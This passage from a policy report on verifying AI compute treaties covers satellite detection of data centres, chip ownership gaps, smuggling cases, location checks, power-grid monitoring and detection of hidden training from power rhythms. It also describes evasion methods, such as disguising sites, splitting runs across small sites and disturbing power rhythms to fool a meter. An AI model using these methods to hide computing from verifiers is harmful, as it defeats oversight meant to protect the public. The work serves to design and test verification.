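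So satellites are much more useful for verifying some rules than others. A 100-day run at California's threshold would need 29,000 H100s, well within the range of sizes that satellites can detect, though a developer with 9,000 could do it in just under 11 months. At the EU threshold, the site would need only about 4 megawatts, a size at which detection hasn't been tested. A site with 1,000 H100s could train for about a month and reach the level at which the draft treaty bans training, and enforcing that ban would take much more than satellites.

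### Owners who hide

Almost everything known about detecting data centres comes from sites whose owners weren't hiding them. American companies file permits and advertise their plans, and even at Horinger, construction started with an official ceremony. A state determined to hide a data centre would probably behave more like Syria, which built its reactor without a visible cooling system.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think concealing 100,000 would be difficult, though not impossible, and they derive a rough upper bound from the number of chips with no known owner. They stress that their conclusions are uncertain, because researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment and intelligence agencies may have better methods than are publicly known. Some agencies already use geophysical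 sensors to look for underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that these sensors could also be used to search for buried data centres.

In 100 days, a site in this range could train a model with between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end exceeds the EU threshold, and the high end also exceeds California's. A verifier that relied on satellites alone could therefore miss the kind of training run that these laws treat as most serious.

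Testing concealment directly would reduce the uncertainty. A few cooperative owners could disguise real data centres of different sizes, and analysts who didn't know the locations could try to find them among ordinary buildings in the same region. The test would measure both misses and false alarms, and it would cost little compared with the data centres.

Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An analyst would then only have to show that a building was suspicious enough to justify a visit, not prove that it was an AI data centre. They also point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden one. Those records could still show the purchase of a cooling system that the owner disguised after installing it.

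## Records of chip smuggling and the case for tracking chips

Satellites have reliably picked out data centres above 10 megawatts, but a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had the chips could probably hide sites of that size, and could link 20 of them through distributed training into the equivalent of one 100,000-chip data centre. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a state could afford it. The possibility of such hidden networks is one of their main reasons for wanting to track chips from the factory onwards.

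### Where the chips come from

Searching for buildings would also send inspectors to many that have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that over 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI. Some of these buildings house classified government networks, and governments would probably resist visits there.

Chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies it with data quickly and is made only by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the processor to the memory in a step called advanced packaging, which no other company can do at a comparable scale.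 Packaging is probably the best place to count chips, because the parts can't work as an AI chip until they are joined.

A treaty would also have to cover China's own chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But Nvidia's total is very large, and Huawei's Horinger site alone already has enough chips for a run above California's threshold. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

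### How many chips are unaccounted for

Nobody tracks chips this way yet, but researchers have tried to work out who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to a company. These figures must be in H100-equivalents rather than chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Five American companies own over 70% of the computing power.

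Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.4 million to other owners, many of them probably ordinary smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace many of these, which would leave about a million with no known owner. That sets an upper limit on secret computing, since a hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for.

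The limit is very loose. On the assumptions used earlier, a million H100s could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, far above every threshold discussed so far. For the accounts alone to rule out a forbidden run, they would have to be much more complete:

| Run to rule out, over 100 days | H100s needed | Share of the 20.2 million that can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% |
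| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1.4% |

A million missing chips is 5%, which is too many even for the last row of the table. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training at 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows the worst case, in which one evader has all the missing chips. They are probably scattered among many owners, but an evader who could wait two years would need only about a seventh as many.

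The total has also grown since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it would be about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 5% of that would be 2.5 million. Keeping the limit where it is therefore requires more complete accounts every year.

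Knowing the owner also doesn't tell a verifier where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not to the developer that trains models on them. It relies mostly on sales figures, and a seller may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, well before they reach a data centre.

### How many chips smugglers have brought to China

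The best record of people evading a rule on AI hardware comes from US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have supplied Chinese buyers ever since.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, so these chips could make up a large part of the missing million.

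The researchers made two estimates and combined them. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, they looked at the black market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can advertise. They multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000) and got 700,000 after allowing for chips that bypass these sellers.

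The first estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If that is 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000, but if it is 10%, the total is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI counted the two cases separately. But prosecutors alleged on 8 December 2026 that defendants in the Supermicro case had diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).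 If both figures include some of the same servers, Epoch AI's total counts them twice.

Other estimates are similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. As a check, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement among these estimates is limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

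Trade statistics offer a more independent check, like the comparisons of two sensors in Brazil and India. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large on one route makes the lowest estimates of smuggling seem less likely.

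### What the prosecutions show

Court cases give much firmer figures for individual schemes. In Houston, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges in Florida against four people. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) covers that case, the Supermicro case and a set of failed orders.

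| Case | Chips or value | Shipments or order | Charges or plea | Lag | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | at least $160 million, including failed exports | from October 2024 | guilty pleas, October 2025 | 12 months at most | up to 10 years in prison, and a company fine of up to twice the gain |
| Florida | 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | from October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months | prosecutors want to confiscate 50 H200s from a failed shipment |
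| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China in spring 2025 | April 2025 for those servers | March 2026 | 11 months | one guilty plea, with sentencing in September 2027 |
| Orders through Thailand | 750 servers worth $170 million, never delivered | October 2023 | arrests, March 2026 | 29 months | none yet in May 2026 |

The maximum penalties for Hsu and Hao Global come from FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. In the Supermicro case, co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

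Prosecutors have also brought a newer case against the owner of a company near Los Angeles (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026), but actual sentences can be far shorter. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026).

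Fines alone probably don't deter smuggling. By the deterrence condition, a fine of twice the gain works only if the authorities catch more than a third of violations, even if smugglers also lose the gain. Epoch AI guesses that only a quarter of smuggling comes to light, including cases reported in the news that never led to charges. A fine of twice the value of the goods would be harsher. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the gain is at most about equal to that price, and catching 20 to 33% of violations would be enough. In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a penalty of that size, fining Applied Materials $252 million for shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China. Prison also deters, but mostly people whom American police can reach.

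A state building a secret AI project would care less about this, because middlemen would take the legal risk. It would pay more on the black market, perhaps $135 to $180 million instead of $90 million for the chips needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

### The smugglers nobody caught

Three of the four lags in the table are about a year, which seems fast compared with the nuclear cases. But large-scale smuggling began only recently. A scheme from 2025 that takes three years to uncover won't appear in court records until 2028, so the known cases from that period are the ones uncovered quickly. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut, says most investigations take years. But the authorities may know about a scheme long before they charge anyone. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's suspicious customer well before the indictment.

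Prosecutions also can't show how many smugglers avoided getting caught or how they differed from those who were caught. Prosecutors in the Thai case obtained a group chat in which the defendants discussed their plans, and more careful people leave less evidence. Public records reveal even less than court cases. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data and found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. It says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

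### Inspectors who counted the wrong servers

The Supermicro case matters for a treaty partly because inspections allegedly failed to detect the smuggling. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors also allege that members of the smuggling group tampered with identifying labels before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

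Inspectors could make this much harder by switching on randomly chosen servers and verifying the identity of the chips inside with a cryptographic key. If 5% of 2,107 servers were fakes, testing about 58 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The Megaspeed case shows the value of comparing two sets of records. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventories of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. Anyone comparing these figures could see, without tracking shipments, that about 50,000 chips were missing. The chips may not have been smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China, but the gap would at least give a treaty inspector a place to start asking questions.

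### Displacement to other countries and to rented chips

Many of the alleged schemes sent chips through countries to which they could be exported without an American licence. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Smugglers may now send chips through other countries. C4ADS traced some diverted shipments through Vietnam and India, which are not on the new list.

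The exemption for American buyers could be another gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether the exemption covers these Chinese-owned companies depends on how the rule treats a foreign parent company.

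Moving the work to where the chips are may be easier still. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips over the internet, which American rules generally allow, and the smuggling estimates don't include this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can verify how a buyer uses the chips, but provide no way to do it. A treaty would have the same problem if it tracked only where chips are, so it would also need to check what declared chips are computing.

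### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check, which measures how quickly a chip answers a server, would make physical smuggling harder. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and returns it. The chip's distance is at most

speed of light × delay / 2

A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and mainland China is farther, so the chip can't be in either. Servers in several places can narrow down its location.

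A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add delays. These can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. To limit the effect of busy networks, the server can send many signals and use the fastest reply. Checks are also harder near borders. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam.

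The main weakness is that the check locates the key rather than the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They expect reliable checks to need better protection against tampering, either in new chips or in a second processor fitted beside existing chips. Ansari argues that hardware for a treaty doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tried. That would work well at declared sites, where inspectors can examine a sample of chips, but not for missing chips.

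An owner can also disconnect a chip, much as a crew can switch off a ship's transmitter. Inspectors would have to treat a long gap in a chip's reports as a reason to visit. Many gaps would be false alarms, because chips fail and data centres close for repairs, but a cluster of gaps from one owner's chips would be worth investigating.

### The dispute over location checks

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location check before export. Gerut lists it among several chip bills still before Congress a year later. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

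In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. The software can help an honest owner show that its chips haven't moved, but smugglers won't install it. Nvidia has also said it will appoint a compliance officer who reports to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes.

Nvidia has argued against building "kill switches" and back doors into chips, because hackers could exploit them and customers would stop trusting American technology. The worry about trust is realistic. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

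A location check needn't include a kill switch, since the chip only has to respond to a query. The check also reveals only the chip's rough position, not what it is computing. But any new software that handles secret keys could contain flaws, so independent researchers should be able to test it. The loss of trust would matter less under a treaty that applied the same requirement to every chipmaker, including Huawei, than under an American law that applied mainly to American exports.

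Nvidia also says that smuggled systems are a poor purchase because it does not service or support them. Yet Chinese buyers have paid well above the normal price for them, so many evidently think they can manage without that support.

### What a chip register would need

A chip register would list each chip, its owner and its location, and location checks and inspections would keep the entries accurate. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, which is surprising given how much of it there seems to be. Governments could start tracking chips before any treaty exists. For example, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) contains draft additions to US export rules that would create a notification requirement for AI chips.

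Registering the chips already in use would be harder than registering new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks or other support for universities and small companies that move their chips into large shared data centres, which would leave fewer owners to check. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, and a treaty could encourage this by promising not to punish anyone for how they got them. Otherwise, hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents could be undeclared from the start.

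The register would also have to track chips until they are destroyed. If owners reported 5% of the 20.2 million as broken in one year, about a million chips would drop off the register, as many as are missing now. Inspectors would need to see the scrapped chips, or at least a random sample of them.

Chips sold before the register began would make up a shrinking share of all the computing power ever sold. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, that share would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. A treaty that limited chip production would slow this decline, so the untracked chips would matter for longer.

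## Engineering estimates and simulations of power monitoring

A chip missing from the register still needs electricity, so grid records might reveal where undeclared chips are running, which would help to verify completeness. At a declared site, a fast power meter might reveal whether the chips are training a model, which is a question of correctness. The published evidence on AI consists of engineering estimates and simulations, but power companies have used similar methods for years to search for cannabis growers and bitcoin miners.

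### Displacement to smaller sites

Distributed training is the main difficulty for completeness. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a run could be moved from one large data centre to many sites below the registration limits, at an added cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. For the hardware alone, he estimates under $2 million at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million at the EU threshold and $3.8 billion at California's. The largest published run of this kind used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the higher figures are extrapolations.

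*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sets out reasons to think that governments can no longer control AI by controlling computing power, though it doesn't endorse that conclusion. Frontier training has been easy to govern because it took place in large data centres owned by a few companies. If it can run over ordinary internet connections, it becomes harder to detect. In a network that no single party coordinates, there may also be nobody to hold responsible and no obvious way to shut the run down.

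They reply that the new methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce the number a developer needs. Controls on chip supply would therefore still matter. Rahman adds that distributed training is less efficient, so an evader needs more chips than for the same run in one place, and there are more chips to find with a chip register. This reply will be more convincing once a good register exists, which will take time because many chips already in use can't support location checks.

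Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the first four:

| Countermeasure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |
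| Caps on internet speed | high | low | extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. The memory limit is the least familiar idea. The draft treaty originally defined an unregistered cluster only by its computing power, but a site's memory also restricts how large a model it can work on. Rahman estimates that limiting both would make an evader use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a secret run at the EU threshold by roughly half. Every extra site needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them might reveal the project. He thinks no single measure would defeat a determined state, but all of them together would make distributed training possible to monitor again.

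Rahman assumes that sites below the limit would be undetectable from their heat or electricity use. For electricity, that now looks too pessimistic.

### A 16-chip site on the power grid

Parshall starts from the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered, 16 H100s. The servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. That is 1.6 kilowatts per chip, slightly more than the 1.4 assumed earlier for large data centres. An average American household uses about 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster uses about as much as 20 households. Parshall considers it very unlikely that anyone could hide such a cluster in a home.

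An AI site also runs around the clock, which most businesses don't. Engineers describe this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while an AI site's would be close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 490,000 American commercial buildings of this size, about 3,700 would look suspicious, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so the real number could be quite different.

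A site with its own meter is therefore fairly easy to find. A site that shares a meter with a much larger user of electricity, such as a factory, is harder to find. Parshall assumes that analysts would notice a hidden site if it accounted for more than a fifth of the host's electricity, and estimates that, on that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States are large enough to hide a 16-chip site.

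Inspectors would then have to visit some of these places at random. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 131 such sites for two years. By the sampling formula, the share of hosts that inspectors must visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.05^(1/131) ≈ 2.3%

or about 5,300 visits over the two years. That is fewer than 3,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections that, by Parshall's count, the US workplace safety agency makes annually.

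The number rises quickly for smaller runs, which need fewer sites:

| Size of the secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if the verifier knows how large the sites are | Inspections a year if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |

Parshall's estimates stop at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, there would be only two sites to find, and the same formula gives about 91,000 inspections a year. Random inspections are therefore a practical way to look for a run above California's threshold, but they would be burdensome at the EU's and probably hopeless at the treaty's.

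Electricity fraud may be a better comparison than workplace safety. The Spanish power company Endesa made about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases. Checking a meter is much quicker than searching a factory for servers, but Endesa's experience suggests that a country could manage tens of thousands of visits a year if it wanted to.

An evader could use fewer, larger sites, but would have fewer places to put them. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could mask it. Inspectors would need only about 330 visits a year to find one. Such inspections would be useful because 3.3 megawatts is well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites have reliably picked out data centres.

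### What the estimate leaves out

The inspection figures assume that grid analysis never misses a site that uses more than a fifth of its host's electricity. When Parshall tried a very simple form of that analysis on real data from 804 meters, it missed 17 to 26% of the simulated sites it should have caught. Sending inspectors to look for the missed sites as well would roughly double the number of visits. If inspectors also found the chips on only half of their visits to the right place, the number would double again, to about 10,000 a year for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still manageable, but for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP the number would be over 90,000.

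These tests and most of the paper's field cases come from its appendices. Parshall says AI wrote the appendices, so their details deserve some extra caution.

Looking for sites from higher up the grid would avoid reading every customer's meter, but it finds them less reliably. Parshall added the recorded power use of AI training jobs to measurements from a California campus. At one building's main meter, a detector detected at least 98% of the times that a 16-chip site switched on. On the campus's main supply, where the total load is about 20 times as large, it did no better than chance. False alarms are also a problem. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power out of local substations, so one false alarm a day on each would add up to 6 million a month.

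A more basic limit is that Parshall assumes the verifier can trust the meters. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that breaks its laws, but much less so when the government itself is hiding the chips and controls the power company. A rival would then need its own sensors on the other country's grid, and the paper doesn't estimate how well those would work. The number of possible hosts also comes from American data, including a 2018 survey of buildings. A country with more heavy industry would probably have more places to search.

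Parshall also leaves out electricity that never reaches the grid. Some data centres already get most of their power that way. A partly submerged one off Shanghai, which opened in May 2026, takes over 95% of its electricity from an offshore wind farm. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge that fully underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to hide computing, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. They are more worried about underground sites and ones disguised as industry. Those might use their own generators, but an inspector could look for the fuel deliveries or other energy supply they would still need.

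### The search for stolen power in British Columbia

Power companies have already found thousands of hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the provincial power company by the early 2010s. Parshall uses police records of growers' lamps to estimate that the stolen power supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites, each with 20 to 32 kilowatts of lighting. Including fans and cooling would give fewer, larger sites. The company had been recording fewer than 600 thefts a year.

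BC Hydro responded by installing 1.93 million smart meters from 2011 onwards, according to its *Smart Metering program*. It later added energy balancing. Sensors measure the electricity that enters a section of the grid, and the company subtracts what its customers' meters record and what the wires lose as heat. If a lot is still missing, somebody in that section is probably stealing, and a crew goes to look. By December 2015 the system had about 9,100 measurement points.

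In a 2016 fact sheet, BC Hydro expected theft to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours or less that year, a reduction of about 80% against a target of 75%. Energy balancing can't explain much of this reduction, because theft had been declining since 2012 and the company began to connect its grid sensors to the system only in October 2014. Most of the early decline must have come from the smart meters, from simpler analysis of their data, or from changes in the cannabis trade. An opposition politician, Adrian Dix, had accused the company of inventing its theft estimates to justify the meters. BC Hydro replied that it had used three independent methods and that a university study supported the result.

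The same reply contains a probable case of displacement. Theft had risen from 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 to 850, and the company linked this to a law that let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. Those lists would include growers who paid for their power but not those who bypassed the meter. The explanation is plausible, but the timing is also consistent with an increase in the number of growers.

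Energy balancing has a serious weakness as a model for AI verification because it finds only electricity nobody pays for, and an AI developer can easily afford its bills. The company had found that over 60% of growers stole their power, which leaves a large minority who didn't. The Tyee (2018) reported that the company knew of suspected growers who used about $50 million worth of electricity a year, but did not volunteer their names to the police as long as they paid. A power company has a financial reason to look for thieves, but a regulator would have to order a search for paying customers with secret chips.

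Governments have ordered similar searches for bitcoin miners. In September 2021 the Chinese government told officials to look for mines in data on abnormal electricity use. Parshall cites figures from Cambridge University that put China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at almost nothing in August 2021 and at 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers took this as a sign of significant underground mining. The figures suggest that many miners had survived the earlier shutdowns, but they don't show that the search failed, because the order was only weeks old.

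There is also a little evidence on speed from the Russian republic of Dagestan, where finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine reportedly takes several weeks to several months. A verifier that quick would interrupt many 4.5-month training runs. But illegal miners often overload the local grid until their neighbours complain, and a developer with a proper grid connection wouldn't reveal itself that way.

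### The dispute over customer lists in Sacramento

The public power company in Sacramento, California, searched paying customers' records for households with high electricity use and sent the police more than 33,000 tips about possible cannabis growers, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). The company lowered its threshold, according to court filings, from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023.

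The search did find growers, and one report from the company led to seven houses with 2,912 plants. But the company's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use. Nguyen (2025), a declaration by one of the customers who sued, describes a visit from two sheriff's deputies in May 2020. They said his home used a lot of electricity and accused him of growing marijuana, which he denied. When he refused to let them search without a warrant, one deputy put a hand over his gun and called him a liar.

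A court has since ended the programme. It ruled that sharing the data broke a state privacy law that protects residents' electricity records, according to EFF, a digital rights group that represents the people who sued.

An AI verifier could avoid much of this dispute by leaving homes out. A 16-chip site uses about seven times as much electricity as the lowest Sacramento threshold, and Parshall expects to find such sites only at commercial and industrial addresses. American law also protects businesses less than homes against searches. The dispute still shows the risk of lowering a threshold over time. The Sacramento company cut its threshold by more than half in nine years, and each cut would have brought in more people with innocent reasons for using that much electricity. A treaty could fix the threshold in its text and have inspectors check a flagged site before anyone calls the police.

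### The rhythm of training

The operator of a declared site might report that its chips only answer users' questions (inference) while secretly using them to train a new model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether one power meter for the whole site could expose this.

The method works because the chips in a large training run are synchronized. They all calculate at once, then pause to exchange results, which takes about 30% less power. This cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. In inference, requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing, so power use varies without a regular pattern.

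The rhythm of a real run isn't perfectly steady either. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip can slow the whole run for hours. A standard test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score, where

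score = (signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training rhythm produces a strong signal whose frequency changes slowly, so it gets a high score. Inference produces scattered strong signals, but a large penalty lowers the score of any path that jumps between them. The meter raises an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of those from simulated sites without a large training run.

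When the operator did not try to hide, this method detected at least 96% of training runs in a single five-minute recording, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. Ordinary smart meters in the United States store a reading every 15 minutes or every hour, so the verifier would have to install its own.

### How well hiding works and what it costs

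An operator who knows about the meter can try to disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight strategies for this at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of runs at 43 of them. The strongest version they found hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

But a day contains 288 such recordings, and the verifier can combine the evidence from all of them. Against the strongest strategy, it caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. The false-alarm rate was about 0.1% over the full day, so a verifier monitoring 1,000 honest sites would wrongly suspect about one a day.

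The other 13% of runs escaped detection. Most of these would probably never be detected, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence didn't build up however long the verifier watched. If the 87% detection rate held in practice, a penalty of about 15% of the gain would be enough to deter an operator who also loses the gain when caught.

In small experiments, disturbing the rhythm this much also made training less efficient, so the operator needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The version of the strategy behind the 13% needed 93% more, or 81% after some tuning. The version that needed 267% more didn't help the operator, since the detector caught every run within six hours. An extra 93% would raise the number of H100s for a 100-day run at the EU threshold from 2,900 to about 5,600, which would make the run harder to fit into a site's accounts.

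All of the detection rates come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power readings because companies keep real measurements secret. The training part of the simulation uses published figures, but they built the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real measurements. If power use during real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, there will be more false alarms. They measured the overhead of hiding training on real hardware, but with a language model of only 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Nobody knows whether the overhead would be as high at full scale.

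Some real measurements support the general idea. The paper cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, though that probe was much faster and closer to the chip than a whole-site meter. The training jobs recorded in Parshall's tests are a reason for caution, because their rhythm repeated only every 10 to 16 seconds instead of about once a second. Those jobs ran on 8 or 16 chips, so they may be a poor guide to large runs. If large runs are as slow, the detector would need to search a wider range of rhythms, which Kimpson and colleagues say is possible with longer frames.

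The meter also detects a rhythm in power use, not training itself. Other scientific computing, inference on a large batch of prepared questions, and the circuits that control a chip's power can all produce a similar pattern, so an honest operator could come under suspicion. Strategies beyond these eight are also possible, though the researchers suggest that a verifier could counter at least one of them by moving the meter closer to the chips.

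In April 2026 Ansari pointed out that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The simulation now provides a first estimate. Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat the test on real equipment. A treaty shouldn't rely on the method until someone has done this at a large data centre.

### Rerunning declared work

A power meter can show that a site is probably training something, but not which model or how large the run is. To check those details, inspectors could repeat part of the operator's declared work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of this check for enforcing AI rules. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how training had produced it. Shavit also wanted regulators to monitor the chip supply so that nobody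 could train on chips that took no snapshots.

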